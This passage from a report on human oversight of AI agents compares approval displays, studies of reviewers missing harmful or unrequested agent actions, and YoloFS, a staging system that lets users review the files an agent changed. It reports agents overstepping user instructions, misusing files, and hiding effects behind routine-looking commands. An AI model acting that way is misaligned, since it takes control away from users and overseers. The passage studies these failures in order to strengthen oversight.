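| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
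| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the auditor example, the consequence statement said that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not that this broke the user's instruction.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. After adjustment, the consequence statement lowered harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the statement may have had no effect. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display.

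The better displays also made reviewers refuse more legitimate requests. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and the same rates applied, reviewers with the consequence statement would stop about eight harmful requests and refuse 140 legitimate ones. Those with the short description would stop four or five and refuse about 80. Reviewers who rarely see a harmful request would probably approve more of both kinds.

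A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. People judged correctly 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record of steps, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the record of steps. Some of the false confidence may have come from green ticks beside requirements the agent had wrongly marked as met.

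Plain language doesn't guarantee careful decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action individually blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. In a second group, a model sent people only ten actions to review, including all seven, but they still approved the seven 46% of the time.

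A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. They set most of their rules to "ask", and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were then asked about. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since some people may have welcomed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. All three groups saw the same plain descriptions, so the study doesn't show whether raw commands would have led to worse decisions.

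Another approach is to show people what the agent has changed. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They found that approval prompts show commands instead of their effects on files, so a routine-looking "python3 setup.py" can hide any code. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on a staged version of the files. At the end, the user reviews which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and can accept or discard the changes. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

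In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the changes corrected the damage themselves in eight. In the other three, the harmful changes remained staged for the user to reject. These results don't show how often users would notice such changes. A literature search found no experiment comparing reviewers who saw raw commands with reviewers who saw predicted effects or differences between states for the same actions.

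There is more evidence about what people want to see. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that nearly all the students in one study were dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action.

In Case B, the reviewer needs to see the customer's message and the second order, as well as an accurate statement of the consequence, such as "Refund £30 for the kettle; this can't be reversed".
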